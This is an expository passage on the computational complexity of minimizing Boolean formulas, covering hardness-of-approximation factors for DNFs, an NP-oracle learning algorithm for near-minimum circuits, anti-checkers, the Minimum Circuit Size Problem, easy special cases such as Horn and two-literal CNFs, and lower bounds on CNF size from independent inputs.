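The m(k + 1) construction from Umans's theorem turns a gap in the length of the shortest implicant into a gap in the size of the smallest DNF. If the shortest implicant has more than rk literals instead of at most k, the smallest DNF has more than m(rk + 1) terms instead of at most m(k + 1). These two bounds differ by a factor of at least r/2. For m = 1,000, k = 10 and r = 20, the factor is about 18, but it would be only about 1.2 with a single copy of the choice.

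However, the new DNF is longer than the original instance. If the original has length N, m can be as large as N², since each term of φ can combine with each literal of X. There are up to N choice terms for each of the m copies, so the DNF is about N³ long, and a gap of about N is only the cube root of that length. For Irredundant, where the optimizer may only delete given terms, the construction can use φ directly. Then m is at most N, the length is about N², and the gap is the square root of the length.

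In 2009, Dick and Umans obtained the following factors, where n is the length of the input and ε is any positive constant.

| Problem | Σ₂ᵖ-hard within a factor of | Factor before 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest Implicant Core | n^(1−ε) | n^(1−ε) |
| Minimum DNF, counting terms or literals | n^(1/3−ε) | n^(1/4−ε) |
| Irredundant, counting terms or literals | n^(1/2−ε) | n^(1/4−ε) |
| Irredundant, counting literals, for DNFs that depend on all their variables | n^(1/2−ε) | n^(1/4−ε) |

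If n is a million, its cube root is 100 and its square root is 1,000. But the theorems describe growth as n increases and do not give a factor for any particular length.

Here n is the length of the whole input, not the number of variables. This matters because, as Gharibian and Hecht explain for related problems, an instance can have many more clauses than variables, so a factor that is large compared with the number of variables may be small compared with the length. No improvement on the factors for DNFs seems to have appeared since 2009.

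### An algorithm that matches the square root

For DNFs that depend on all their variables, Dick and Umans also give an algorithm for Irredundant that comes within a constant times √n of the fewest literals. It runs in randomized polynomial time with an NP oracle.

If R is at least √n, the algorithm returns the DNF unchanged. Every equivalent formula must contain all R variables, so the minimum has at least √n literals, and the input, which has n, is at most √n times as large. For example, a DNF with 10,000 literals and R = 200 is at most 50 times as large as the minimum.

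If R is less than √n, the algorithm builds a new DNF by adding terms one at a time, always picking a term with few literals per newly covered input. It estimates how many inputs a term would newly cover by a standard method of approximate counting. Each random parity condition imposed on a set of inputs discards about half of them, so the number of conditions that can be imposed before no inputs remain indicates the size of the set. An NP oracle is used to check whether any inputs remain. The algorithm stops when the oracle confirms that the new DNF covers every input the old one did.

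To see why the result is small, let OPT be the smallest possible number of literals, and suppose u inputs are still uncovered. Terms with OPT literals in total can cover all of them, so some term uses at most OPT/u literals per newly covered input. The algorithm's estimates may be wrong by a constant factor, so the term it chooses uses at most a constant times OPT/u. Adding up OPT/u as u falls from its initial value to 1 gives at most about OPT times the natural logarithm of that initial value, and the result has at most a constant times that many literals. There are at most 2ᴿ inputs to cover, and the natural logarithm of 2ᴿ is about 0.7R, which is less than √n. With 60 variables, this logarithm is about 42.

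For this problem, then, the square root is the limit unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. Dick and Umans call this somewhat surprising, since it had been natural to expect a limit of n^(1−ε) for all of these problems. They leave open how closely one can approximate the others. For minimum DNF, returning the input works just as well when there are many variables, but the greedy step is harder because the algorithm would have to search all the implicants of the function, of which there can be exponentially many, instead of just the given terms.

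### Near-minimum circuits by majority vote

The algorithm for circuits comes from learning theory. In the model it uses, a learner identifies an unknown function by proposing circuits, and a teacher either confirms each proposal or returns an input on which it is wrong. *Oracles and queries that are sufficient for exact learning* (Bshouty, Cleve and colleagues, 1996) showed that a randomized algorithm with an NP oracle can learn any circuit this way in expected polynomial time. If we already have a circuit C for the function, the oracle can also act as the teacher, because finding an input on which two circuits differ is an NP problem.

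The following algorithm is based on Tamon (2014), *Learning with the Aid of an Oracle*. It tries each size i in increasing order and keeps a list of inputs that is empty at first.

1. Call a circuit of size i a candidate if it agrees with C on every input in the list. Ask the oracle whether there are any candidates. If there are none, increase i by one and start again with an empty list.
2. Use the oracle to draw random candidates, each with equal probability. Their number should be a suitable constant times d, where d is the number of input variables.
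3. Build a circuit that takes a majority vote among them, and ask the oracle whether it differs from C on any input. If not, output it.
4. Otherwise, find an input on which it differs, add this input to the list and return to step 1.

The sample's vote replaces a vote among all candidates, which would need an exponentially large circuit. If at least three quarters of all candidates are right on an input, a majority of the sample is almost certainly right on it too. With a large enough sample, this holds for all 2ᵈ inputs at once. So when the sample's vote is wrong on an input, usually more than a quarter of all candidates are wrong on it, and adding that input to the list eliminates them. The number of circuits of size i is at most exponential in a polynomial, so polynomially many rounds are enough.

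Let s be the size of the smallest circuit equivalent to C. When i reaches s, that circuit always remains a candidate, so the algorithm must find an equivalent circuit by then. Its output combines O(d) circuits of size at most s, and the bound in the literature is

O(ds + d log d).

Fortnow, Impagliazzo and colleagues, in *On the Complexity of Succinct Zero-Sum Games*, obtain the same bound with an algorithm that learns to play a game between circuits and inputs. The algorithm may occasionally report failure, but any circuit it outputs is equivalent to C. Umans's 2006 survey also adapts a learning algorithm to approximate minimization problems at the second level.

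If C is less than about d times as large as the minimum, this guarantee adds nothing, because C is already that close. The result matters more for theory than for practice, since it limits how hard the approximation can be. Suppose it were Σ₂ᵖ-hard to distinguish circuits with an equivalent of size k from circuits whose smallest equivalent is larger than the bound above with k in place of s. One could then solve every problem in Σ₂ᵖ by applying the reduction, running the algorithm and looking at the size of the output. The random choices of a successful run would be a short certificate for either answer, checkable with an NP oracle, so the hierarchy would again collapse to its second level.

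Succinct Set Cover has a similar limit. For instances with d variables, a randomized algorithm with an NP oracle can distinguish those that have a cover of size k from those in which every cover has size at least kd/log d. This follows from two results of Fortnow and colleagues, and it holds even when a circuit describes exponentially many sets.

It is unclear whether the algorithm for circuits needs random choices. Fortnow and colleagues show that a deterministic version of their general method for such games would imply that some problems solvable in exponential time with an NP oracle have no polynomial-size circuits, which nobody knows how to prove. The algorithm also chooses each question based on earlier answers, and this may be necessary too. According to Tamon, Aaronson showed in *Oracles Are Subtle But Not Malicious* (2006) that no "relativizing" argument, meaning one that still works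 when all algorithms gain access to the same extra oracle, can establish that the questions could be asked all at once.

### Why the vote does not work for DNFs

This algorithm does not contradict the hardness results for DNFs, because a majority vote among DNFs is usually not a DNF, even though a majority vote among circuits is a circuit. If the smallest DNF has s terms, the algorithm yields a three-level formula of size O(sd²/log² d), as Tamon reports. Turning this formula back into a DNF could make it exponentially larger. The algorithm also does not estimate s well. It may succeed with DNFs much smaller than s, because a vote among small DNFs can compute functions that have no small DNF.

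The method works for general formulas, but with a larger factor. The majority function on d inputs has a formula of size polynomial in d, so a majority vote among O(d) formulas of size s has a formula of size s times a fixed power of d. Approximating the minimum formula size within a factor larger than this power of d is therefore not Σ₂ᵖ-hard unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses.

### Short lists that defeat every small circuit

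When the learning algorithm runs out of candidates at some size i, its list of inputs proves that C has no equivalent of size i, because every circuit of that size is wrong on at least one input in the list. Lipton and Young (1994) call such a list an *anti-checker* in *Simple Strategies for Large Zero-Sum Games with Applications to Complexity Theory*. For example, the inputs 11, 10 and 01 prove that no circuit without gates computes xy. Such a circuit can only output x, y or a constant. The constant 0 is wrong on 11, x and the constant 1 are wrong on 10, and y is wrong on 01.

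Lipton and Young proved that short anti-checkers exist for every function, provided the circuits to be defeated are considerably smaller than the smallest correct one. They measure size by the number of bits in a circuit's description. Let t be the size of the smallest circuit for a function with d inputs, where d is sufficiently large. If

s ≤ tε²/(3d),

there is a list of s/ε² inputs, possibly with repetitions, on which every circuit of size s is wrong at least a fraction 1/2 − ε of the time.

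With ε = 1/3, the condition is s ≤ t/(27d), the list has 9s inputs, and every circuit of size s is wrong on at least one sixth of them. Suppose d = 100 is large enough for the theorem and t is 2,700,000 bits. Then s can be 1,000 bits, and the list contains 9,000 of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs. Every circuit of 1,000 bits is wrong on at least 1,500 inputs in the list.

The proof uses a game in which one player picks a circuit of size s and the other picks an input. The second player wins a point from the first if the circuit is wrong on that input. Both may choose at random. By von Neumann's min-max theorem, there is a value V such that the circuit player has a strategy that is wrong with probability at most V on every input, and the input player has a strategy that makes every circuit of size s wrong with probability at least V.

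First, V must be close to 1/2. If it were 1/2 − δ with δ not small, one could draw about d/δ² circuits from the circuit player's strategy and take their majority vote. The vote would be wrong on any one input with probability less than 2⁻ᵈ, so for some choice of circuits it would be right on all 2ᵈ inputs. This would give a correct circuit of size about ds/δ², which is impossible when s is so much smaller than t/d.

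Next, we draw about s/ε² inputs from the input player's strategy. For a given circuit, the fraction of these inputs on which it errs is unlikely to be much below V. With the constants in the proof, the probability that this fraction is below 1/2 − ε is less than 2⁻ˢ. There are at most 2ˢ circuits to consider, so there is a list on which every one of them errs on at least a 1/2 − ε fraction of the inputs.

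Anti-checkers change the quantifiers in the claim that no smaller circuit exists. D is a circuit, and L is a list of O(s) inputs.

| Claim | With its quantifiers |
|---|---|
| C has no equivalent of size at most s | ∀D of size at most s, ∃x: D(x) ≠ C(x) |
| A short list defeats all circuits of size at most s | ∃L, ∀D of size at most s: D differs from C on some input in L |

The first claim has the Π₂ᵖ pattern, in which x may depend on D. The second has the Σ₂ᵖ pattern, because the same list must work for every D. Checking whether D differs from C somewhere on the list takes polynomial time. As with the lists of inputs for minimum DNFs, one can verify L with a single query to an NP oracle, but L, unlike those lists, is always short.

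The second claim always implies the first. The converse holds when the smallest equivalent of C is larger than 12ds, because the theorem with ε just below 1/2 then provides a list of slightly more than 4s inputs. If the smallest equivalent is larger than s but not larger than 12ds, the first claim is true but there may be no short list. Lipton and Young use the same idea to show that a Σ₂ᵖ procedure can estimate the circuit size of any NP-complete problem within a factor proportional to the number of inputs.

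A list of 9s inputs can't prove that a function needs circuits much larger than ds, because a circuit of size O(ds) can store the right answers for all the inputs on the list.

The voting argument extends anti-checkers to general formulas, with a fixed power of d in place of 12d. So if the smallest equivalent of a formula is larger than k by that power of d, there is a short certificate, checkable with an NP oracle, that the formula has no equivalent of size at most k.

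## Kinds of input for which minimization is easier

Minimization is hard at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy partly because it is hard to check whether even a single candidate is equivalent to the input. If equivalence can be checked in polynomial time, the problem is in NP, because a smaller equivalent can be verified quickly once it is given. This is the case when the input is a complete truth table, and for some restricted kinds of formula. Finding the smallest equivalent often remains NP-hard, but in a few cases it can also be done in polynomial time.

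### Starting from a truth table

The truth table of a function of d variables has N = 2ᵈ rows. Evaluating a candidate DNF on every row and comparing the results with the table takes time polynomial in N. The candidate never needs more than N terms, because every function has a DNF with one term for each row where the output is 1. Deciding from the truth table whether a function has a DNF with at most k terms is therefore in NP.

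Minimization from a truth table is easier only relative to the length of the input. The table can be too long to write down even when a formula for the same function fits on one line.

The standard exact method is named after the philosopher W. V. Quine and Edward McCluskey. Quine posed the problem in 1952, and McCluskey found the same algorithm in 1956 while working on circuit design, according to *Hardness of Approximate Two-level Logic Minimization and PAC Learning with Membership Queries* (Feldman 2005). The method has two stages.

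The first stage lists all the prime implicants. It starts with one full term for each row where the output is 1, and merges any two terms that differ only in the sign of one variable. For example, xȳz and xȳz̄ merge into xȳ. It then merges the results in the same way, and the terms that never merge are the prime implicants. Each variable is either plain, negated or absent in a term, so there are at most 3ᵈ terms, or about N^1.58, which is polynomial in N.

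The second stage chooses as few prime implicants as possible that together cover every row with output 1. This is a set cover problem. For the function that is true when x, y and z are not all equal, it looks like this:

| Prime implicant | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xȳ | | | | ✓ | ✓ | |
| x̄y | | ✓ | ✓ | | | |
| xz̄ | | | | ✓ | | ✓ |
| x̄z | ✓ | | ✓ | | | |
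| yz̄ | | ✓ | | | | ✓ |
| ȳz | ✓ | | | | ✓ | |

As before, the three terms xȳ, yz̄ and x̄z are enough, and no two terms would be.

For some functions, the table allows only one choice of terms. The prime implicants of xy ∨ x̄z are xy, x̄z and yz. Only xy covers the input 110 and only x̄z covers 001, so both terms are needed, and together they cover every input that makes the function true. In the table above, however, each input has two terms that cover it, so an exact method has to search.

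A faster method is to keep picking a term that covers the most uncovered inputs. Here it might pick xȳ and then x̄y. No single term covers both remaining inputs, 001 and 110, so it needs two more. If it picks x̄z and xz̄, the result is the four-term DNF given earlier as an example of one that is irredundant but not minimum. In general, this greedy method uses at most about ln N times the minimum number of terms. For 20 variables, which give about a million rows, the factor is at most 15.

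### Why the covering problem is still hard

Set cover remains NP-complete even when restricted to instances that come from truth tables. Masek proved this in 1979 by a long reduction from circuit satisfiability that he never published. *Minimizing DNF Formulas and AC0 Circuits Given a Truth Table*, by Allender, Hellerstein and colleagues, gives a much simpler proof. It starts from a covering problem with n points in three groups, where each set contains exactly one point from each group. Deciding whether k of these sets cover all the points is NP-complete.

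The first step is to build a truth table in which some rows are "don't care" rows, where a DNF may give either output:

1. Give each point its own code of q bits, exactly half of them ones. A q of about log n is enough. With q = 8, for example, there are 70 codes.
2. Use 3q variables, in one block of q for each group. Each point gets an input that has the point's code in its group's block and zeros elsewhere. The output on these inputs is 1.
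3. Each set gets an input, its *top*, that has the codes of its three points in the three blocks. An input is *below* a top if it is the top itself or results from changing some of the top's ones to zeros. All inputs below a top are "don't care", except for those that belong to points.
4. On all other inputs, the output is 0.

Each set corresponds to the term that contains x̄ⱼ for every position j where the set's top has a 0. This term is true exactly on the inputs below the top. It covers exactly the inputs of the set's points, because changing ones to zeros cannot turn one code into another with the same number of ones. So k sets that cover all the points give a correct DNF with k terms.

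Conversely, for any term of a correct DNF, consider the input with the most ones among those that make the term true. The required output on this input is not 0, so the input is below the top of some set A. All other inputs that make the term true are also below that top, so A contains every point the term covers. Replacing each term with such a set gives a cover with no more sets than the DNF has terms.

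For 70 points, the table has 24 variables and about 17 million rows. An earlier reduction by Gimpel used one variable per point, which would require 2⁷⁰ rows.

The second step, which does come from Gimpel, removes the "don't care" rows by adding two variables, y₁ and y₂. Where the old output was 0, the new output is always 0. Where it was 1, the new output is 1 exactly when y₁ = y₂ = 1. Where it was "don't care", the new output is 1 if y₁ = y₂ = 1, if only y₁ is 1 and the old variables contain an odd number of ones, or if only y₂ is 1 and they contain an even number.

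Each of the s "don't care" inputs now needs its own term. In the further case, changing any old variable changes the parity and makes the output 0, so the term must contain all the old variables. But it can omit one of the y variables and then also cover the row with y₁ = y₂ = 1. The other terms can therefore still cover the "don't care" inputs or not. So the new table has a DNF with k + s terms exactly when the old one had a correct DNF with k terms.

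Approximation is also hard, though much smaller factors are possible than when the input is a DNF. Feldman proved that approximating the minimum number of terms within a factor of d^γ is NP-hard for some constant γ > 0. Allender and colleagues independently proved a similar result under a stronger assumption. They also constructed functions for which the greedy method produces a DNF larger than the minimum by a factor proportional to d. A gap remains between the hardness factor of d^γ and the greedy method's factor of order d.

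### The smallest circuit for a truth table

The Minimum Circuit Size Problem (MCSP) is to decide, given a truth table and a number k, whether some circuit with at most k gates computes the function. It is in NP for the same reason as the DNF problem. Every function of d variables has a circuit with about 2ᵈ/d gates, so the size of a candidate is at most polynomial in N. But nobody has proved that MCSP is NP-hard. According to Murray and Williams in *On the (Non) NP-Hardness of Computing Circuit Complexity*, Leonid Levin, who co-discovered NP-completeness, reportedly delayed publishing his first results because he wanted to include such a proof.

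There is strong evidence that MCSP has no polynomial-time algorithm. Cryptography relies on *pseudorandom functions*, which have small circuits but which no efficient test can tell apart from random functions. Almost all random functions need circuits of close to the maximum size, so a fast algorithm for MCSP could tell the two apart. An efficient randomized algorithm could also factor integers if it had a subroutine for MCSP.

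This evidence does not prove that MCSP is NP-hard, and such a proof would settle other open questions. Kabanets and Cai showed in 2000 that if the reduction in the proof chose k based only on the length of its input, some problems solvable in exponential time would have no polynomial-size circuits. Murray and Williams removed the restriction on k, proving that if MCSP is NP-hard under any polynomial-time many-one reduction, then EXP ≠ ZPP. EXP is the class of problems solvable in exponential time, and ZPP is the class of problems a randomized algorithm can solve without error in expected polynomial time. Almost everyone believes these classes differ, but nobody has proved it.

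To see the connection, suppose that MCSP is NP-hard and that EXP = ZPP.

1. Every problem in ZPP has polynomial-size circuits, so every problem in EXP would have them too.
2. Take any problem in NEXP, the version of NP with exponential instead of polynomial time. If we pad each instance x with exponentially many extra symbols, the problem is in NP, because the time allowed depends on the length of the input. The supposed reduction then translates the padded x into a truth table T and a number k.
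3. An exponential-time algorithm can compute any chosen bit of T from x. By step 1, a circuit of size polynomial in the length of x can do so as well. With x fixed, this is a small circuit for the function that T describes.
4. To find the minimum circuit size for T, it is therefore enough to try all circuits up to that polynomial size, which takes exponential time. So every problem in NEXP would be in EXP.
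5. Since ZPP is contained in NP, NEXP would equal NP. But this is known to be false, because NEXP contains problems that are not in NP.

Reductions to MCSP are hard to construct because they must produce functions that need large circuits, and functions that are easy to produce this way tend to have small ones. Most textbook NP-completeness proofs use reductions that make local changes, so any single output bit can be computed after reading only a little of the input. Murray and Williams also showed that no reduction to MCSP from certain simple problems can compute each output bit in at most n^δ steps, for any δ < 1/2, where n is the input length. One such problem is deciding whether a string has an odd number of ones.

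Several variants of MCSP are settled:

- **Functions with several outputs.** Ilango, Loff and Oliveira (2020), in *NP-Hardness of Circuit Minimization for Multi-Output Functions*, proved NP-hardness under randomized reductions. They built on a simpler proof for a version in which circuits get certain extra functions as free inputs.
- **Partial functions**, whose tables contain "don't care" rows. Ilango proved in 2020 that this version has no polynomial-time algorithm if the *exponential time hypothesis* (ETH) holds, which says that satisfiability takes exponential time even with three literals per clause. Hirahara later proved NP-hardness under randomized reductions.
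- **Formulas instead of circuits.** Ilango's method also led to a proof that finding the smallest formula for a complete truth table is hard under ETH.

Carmosino, Dang and Jackman report in *Simple Circuit Extensions for XOR in PTIME* (2025) that the question was still open in November 2025, even under ETH, for circuits and complete truth tables with one output. They studied whether Ilango's method could be extended to this case. The method starts from a function f whose smallest circuits are known exactly, and uses the problem of deciding whether a larger function with m extra variables needs only m more gates. For partial functions, this problem is hard even when f is an OR. For complete truth tables, it is easy when f is an OR, and Carmosino and colleagues proved that it is also easy when f is the parity function. They suggest trying functions that select one of many inputs, but nobody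 knows the exact minimum circuit size of these functions.

### Formulas made of simple clauses

Some formulas are short but still easy to compare. Results about them usually concern conjunctive normal forms (CNFs), which are ANDs of clauses. The negation of a CNF is a DNF of the same size, so Umans's theorem applies to CNFs too.

Suppose first that every clause has the form x̄ ∨ y, which means "if x, then y". We can draw it as an arrow from x to y. Two such CNFs are equivalent exactly when the same variables are reachable from each variable, which is easy to check. For example, the arrows

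x → y, y → x, x → z, z → x

say that x, y and z are all equal. Deleting any one of them would change the function, but the three arrows x → y, y → z and z → x say the same thing. These two CNFs are the negations of the four-term and three-term DNFs in the earlier example.

A polynomial-time algorithm can find the smallest set of arrows that preserves a directed graph's reachability, and the method extends to all CNFs with at most two literals per clause. The algorithm may add new arrows. If it could only delete them, the problem would be NP-hard, because a graph in which every node can reach every other can be cut down to one arrow per node without changing reachability only if some cycle visits each node exactly once.

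In a *Horn* formula, each clause has at most one literal without negation. A clause can have several conditions, as in "if x and y, then z". Equivalence is still easy to check. A Horn formula implies this clause exactly when assuming x and y and repeatedly applying the formula's rules leads to z or a contradiction. Two Horn formulas are equivalent when each implies every clause of the other. At least one smallest CNF for a Horn formula is itself Horn, so the minimization problem is in NP.

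But minimizing a Horn CNF is NP-complete, as researchers working on databases and hypergraphs found in the 1980s. Čepek and Gurský report in *On the Gap between the Complexity of SAT and Minimization* that this holds whether the goal is to minimize the number of clauses or the number of literals, even with at most three literals per clause, so rules with two conditions are enough to make minimization hard. If the rules are acyclic, meaning that no chain of them leads from a variable back to itself, minimization is easy again, because removing unnecessary literals and clauses always leads to the one minimum CNF.

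The same is true when each clause is an equation that fixes the parity of some variables, such as x ⊕ y ⊕ z = 1, where ⊕ is exclusive OR. If the equations have a solution and none of them follows from the others, each one halves the number of solutions, so k equations in n variables leave 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ solutions. Two equivalent sets of this kind have the same solutions and therefore the same number of equations, so every irredundant set is minimum.

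Hemaspaandra and Schnoor classified the CNF problem by the types of clause allowed. They measured size by the number of clauses and assumed that no type can be split into clauses with fewer variables. Minimization is in P for parity equations, for clauses with two variables, and for simple implications combined with either ORs of unnegated variables or ORs of negated ones. The remaining Horn and dual-Horn cases are NP-complete. In all other cases, the problem is coNP-hard if single literals are also allowed as clauses.

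The assumption about splitting is necessary. Minimization is easy if every clause has the form x ∨ y, but it becomes NP-hard if x ∨ yz and x ∨ yzw are also allowed, even though these are just shorthand for two or three clauses of the first form. If we draw each clause x ∨ y as an edge between x and y, then x ∨ yzw stands for three edges that meet at x. In a graph with three edges at every node, using as few clauses as possible means finding the smallest set of nodes that touches every edge, which is a standard NP-complete problem.

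### Easy satisfiability is not enough

A CNF is *matched* if each clause can be paired with a different variable that occurs in it. Such a CNF is always satisfiable, because setting each clause's variable appropriately makes that clause true. But Čepek and Gurský report that minimizing matched CNFs is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, just as it is for CNFs in general.

The reason is that equivalence is still hard to check. Take any CNF F with clauses C₁, …, Cₘ, and add a new variable to each clause:

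G = (C₁ ∨ t₁) ∧ … ∧ (Cₘ ∨ tₘ).

This CNF is matched, whatever F is. It remains matched if we add the clause t₁ ∨ … ∨ tₘ, since we can match C₁ to one of its original variables and the new clause to t₁. The new clause changes the function exactly when G can be true with every tᵢ equal to 0, which means that F is satisfiable. So G is equivalent to the longer CNF exactly when F is unsatisfiable.

Minimization is also very easy for *monotone* DNFs, which contain no negated variables. One only has to delete each term that contains all the variables of another, so x ∨ xy ∨ yz becomes x ∨ yz. This works because setting the variables of any prime implicant to 1 and all others to 0 makes it the only prime implicant that is true. Every DNF made of prime implicants must therefore include it, and the given DNF must already contain it. Goldsmith, Hagen and Mundhenk proved that this minimization needs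 only logarithmic memory.

Equivalence is coNP-complete even for formulas without negation if AND and OR may be nested freely. Given a CNF F, let F′ be F with every x̄ᵢ replaced by a new variable xᵢ′, and let D be x₁x₁′ ∨ … ∨ xₙxₙ′. Then F is unsatisfiable exactly when F′ ∨ D is equivalent to D. If some input makes F′ true and D false, no pair xᵢ, xᵢ′ has two ones. In each pair with two zeros, we can change one of them to 1. This keeps F′ true because F′ has no negations, and it gives an input that satisfies F. Conversely, any input that satisfies F makes F′ true and D false if we set each xᵢ′ to the opposite of xᵢ.

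The earlier reduction from equivalence to circuit minimization adds only ANDs and ORs to the two formulas, so minimization is also coNP-hard for formulas and circuits without negation.

### Which connectives make minimization hard

Hemaspaandra and Schnoor proved a general version of this result in 2011. It covers both formulas and circuits, where the input and the smaller equivalent may use only connectives from a given finite set. Minimization is in P if the connectives are all ORs, all ANDs, or all XORs. In these cases, a connective may also ignore some of its inputs or be constant, and an XOR may be negated. For every other finite set, minimization is coNP-hard.

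Formulas that use only XOR are easy to minimize because two occurrences of the same variable cancel. For example, x ⊕ y ⊕ x ⊕ z is equivalent to y ⊕ z. To find out whether an XOR formula depends on a variable, one can set all the other variables to 0 and see whether changing that variable changes the output.

The survey *Modal Fragments* (Bezhanishvili, ten Cate and colleagues, 2026) lists this theorem along with a similar one for equivalence, which is coNP-complete for exactly those sets of connectives for which minimization is coNP-hard. The survey gives no better lower bound that covers all the hard sets. Hemaspaandra and Schnoor left open where the hard cases lie between coNP and Σ₂ᵖ, except for formulas with AND, OR and NOT.

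The table lists the main cases. Unless it says otherwise, the smaller equivalent must be of the same kind as the input.

| Input | Checking equivalence | Minimization |
|---|---|---|
| Formula with AND, OR and NOT | coNP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| DNF or CNF | coNP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Matched CNF | coNP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Circuit with AND, OR and NOT | coNP-complete | coNP-hard and in Σ₂ᵖ |
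| Formula with AND and OR only | coNP-complete | coNP-hard and in Σ₂ᵖ |
| Truth table, smallest DNF | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Truth table, smallest circuit | polynomial time | in NP; NP-hardness open in November 2025 |
| Truth table with several outputs, smallest circuit | polynomial time | NP-complete under randomized reductions |
| Horn CNF | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| CNF with at most two literals per clause | polynomial time | polynomial time |
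| Monotone DNF | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| Set of parity equations | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| Formula with only ANDs, only ORs or only XORs | polynomial time | polynomial time |

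## How minimality is proved for particular functions

The hardness results apply to methods that must work for every input, so they do not rule out proving that a particular formula or circuit is minimum. Such a proof needs a lower bound, which usually comes from a property of the function or from a computer search that rules out every smaller candidate.

The simplest proof uses the fact that a formula must contain every variable on which its function depends. A formula that contains each of these variables only once is therefore minimum. For example, x(y ∨ z) is minimum because its output changes between inputs 110 and 010, which differ only in x, between 110 and 100, which differ only in y, and between 101 and 100, which differ only in z. The same method works for a formula with 1,000 variables that each occur once, and it needs at most 2,000 inputs, two per variable. But the lower bound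 it gives is at most the number of variables, or twice that number if one counts a variable and its negation separately, so it cannot prove that a much longer formula is minimum.

### Inputs that cannot share a clause

For CNFs, there is a stronger lower bound on the number of clauses. A CNF is false on an input exactly when at least one of its clauses is false there. An *implicate* of a function f is a clause that is false only on inputs where f is false, so every clause of a CNF for f is an implicate of f. Two inputs on which f is false are *independent* if no implicate of f is false on both. If f has k such inputs that are pairwise independent, every CNF for f needs a different clause for each, so it has at least k clauses. The largest such k is called ess(f). The earlier argument that 100, 010 and 001 need three different terms in a DNF is the same, with true inputs and terms in place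 of false inputs and clauses.

To prove that two inputs are independent, it is enough to find a third input where f is true and which matches them on every variable where they agree. A clause that is false on both inputs can only use those variables, so it is also false on the third input and cannot be an implicate. Conversely, if there is no such third input, the clause that is false exactly when those variables have the shared values is an implicate, so the two inputs are not independent. One can therefore prove that ess(f) is at least k by listing k inputs where f is false and, for each pair of them, one such third input.

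For example, let f be true when an odd number of x, y and z are true. It is false on 000, 011, 101 and 110. Any two of these inputs differ in exactly two positions, and changing only one of those positions gives an input with an odd number of ones, where f is true. All four inputs are therefore independent of each other, and the CNF

(x ∨ y ∨ z)(x ∨ ȳ ∨ z̄)(x̄ ∨ y ∨ z̄)(x̄ ∨ ȳ ∨ z)

has the fewest possible clauses. The same argument proves that a CNF for the parity of n variables needs 2ⁿ⁻¹ clauses, which is 524,288 for 20 variables.

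### Functions for which this bound is too low

The bound ess(f) is not always equal to the minimum number of clauses. Boros, Čepek and Makino (2017), in *Strong Duality in Horn minimization*, mention a Horn function of four variables for which ess(f) is 4 but the smallest CNF has five clauses. The following function has these properties:

f = (x̄ ∨ ȳ ∨ z)(x̄ ∨ y ∨ z̄)(x ∨ ȳ ∨ z̄)(w̄ ∨ x)(w̄ ∨ y).

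If any two of x, y and z are true, so is the third, and if w is true, so are the other three. Writing inputs in the order wxyz, f is true on 0000, 0100, 0010, 0001, 0111 and 1111. The ten inputs on which it is false fall into four groups:

- 0110 and 1110, where x̄ ∨ ȳ ∨ z is false
- 0101 and 1101, where x̄ ∨ y ∨ z̄ is false
- 0011 and 1011, where x ∨ ȳ ∨ z̄ is false
- 1000, 1100, 1010 and 1001, where at least two of the implicates w̄ ∨ x, w̄ ∨ y and w̄ ∨ z are false

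No two inputs in the same group are independent. In the last group, this is because any two inputs share at least one of the three implicates. So ess(f) is at most 4, and it is exactly 4 because the inputs 0110, 0101, 0011 and 1000 are pairwise independent.

But four clauses are not enough. The inputs 1100, 1010 and 1001 agree only on w = 1, so a clause that is false on all three could contain only w̄. That clause is also false on 1111, where f is true, so these three inputs need at least two clauses. All three inputs are also independent of 0110, 0101 and 0011, which need three further clauses, so the total is at least five.

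The bound fails here because any two of 1100, 1010 and 1001 can share a clause, but all three cannot. Hellerstein and Kletenik (2013), in *On the gap between ess(f) and cnf_size(f)*, show that the bound can fail by much more. They start from a covering problem with m points and one set for every pair of points. Covering all the points takes at least m/2 sets, yet no two points are independent, because some set contains both.

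They then turn the covering problem into a Boolean function, using the method described earlier for truth tables with "don't care" rows. They work with DNFs, whose negations are CNFs. Removing s "don't care" rows adds s terms, which could hide the difference, so they use s copies of the covering problem. If m is even, the smallest DNF has s(m/2 + 1) terms, but at most 2s inputs are independent of each other. For m = 1,000, the function has 2,003 variables, and the lower bound from independent inputs is too low by a factor of at least 250.

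This first construction uses about two variables per point. With shorter codes for the points, about log m variables are enough, and the factor becomes 2^Θ(n), where n is the number of variables. The factor could not be much larger, because every function of more than one variable has a CNF with at most 2ⁿ⁻¹ clauses. Hellerstein and Kletenik also consider, for a fixed k, sets of inputs of which no k can share a clause. The size of such a set divided by k − 1 is also a lower bound, but they show that this bound can also be too low by an exponential factor.

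Complexity theory already suggested that ess(f) is sometimes smaller than the number of clauses in the smallest CNF for f. A list of k independent inputs is a short proof that every CNF for f has at least k clauses, so if ess(f) were always exact, CNF minimization would be in coNP and the polynomial hierarchy would collapse. Hellerstein and Kletenik constructed functions with this gap, proving that it exists without assuming anything about the hierarchy.

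### Classes for which it is exact

Kučera, Savický and Čepek (2012), in *Boolean functions with a simple certificate for CNF complexity*, call a function *coverable* if ess(f) equals the minimum number of clauses. Every coverable function has a certificate of its minimum CNF size that a computer can check in polynomial time. The following classes contain only coverable functions:

- monotone functions, as Hellerstein and Kletenik note
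- functions that have a CNF with at most two literals per clause
- acyclic Horn functions, and the wider class of quasi-acyclic ones, according to Kucera, Boros and colleagues, in *Coverable Boolean Functions*
- CQ Horn functions, a class that allows certain cycles among the rules, as Kučera and Čepek proved in *Disjoint essential sets of implicates of a CQ Horn function* (2011)

If a class contains only coverable functions and equivalence is easy to check, minimization for that class is in both NP and coNP, so it is not NP-hard unless NP = coNP. *Boolean functions with a simple certificate for CNF complexity* states that every class its authors knew how to minimize in polynomial time is coverable. However, finding the list of independent inputs can be difficult. Deciding whether ess(f) is at least k is NP-complete for Horn CNFs with three literals per clause. It is NP-complete even when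 the input is a complete truth table.

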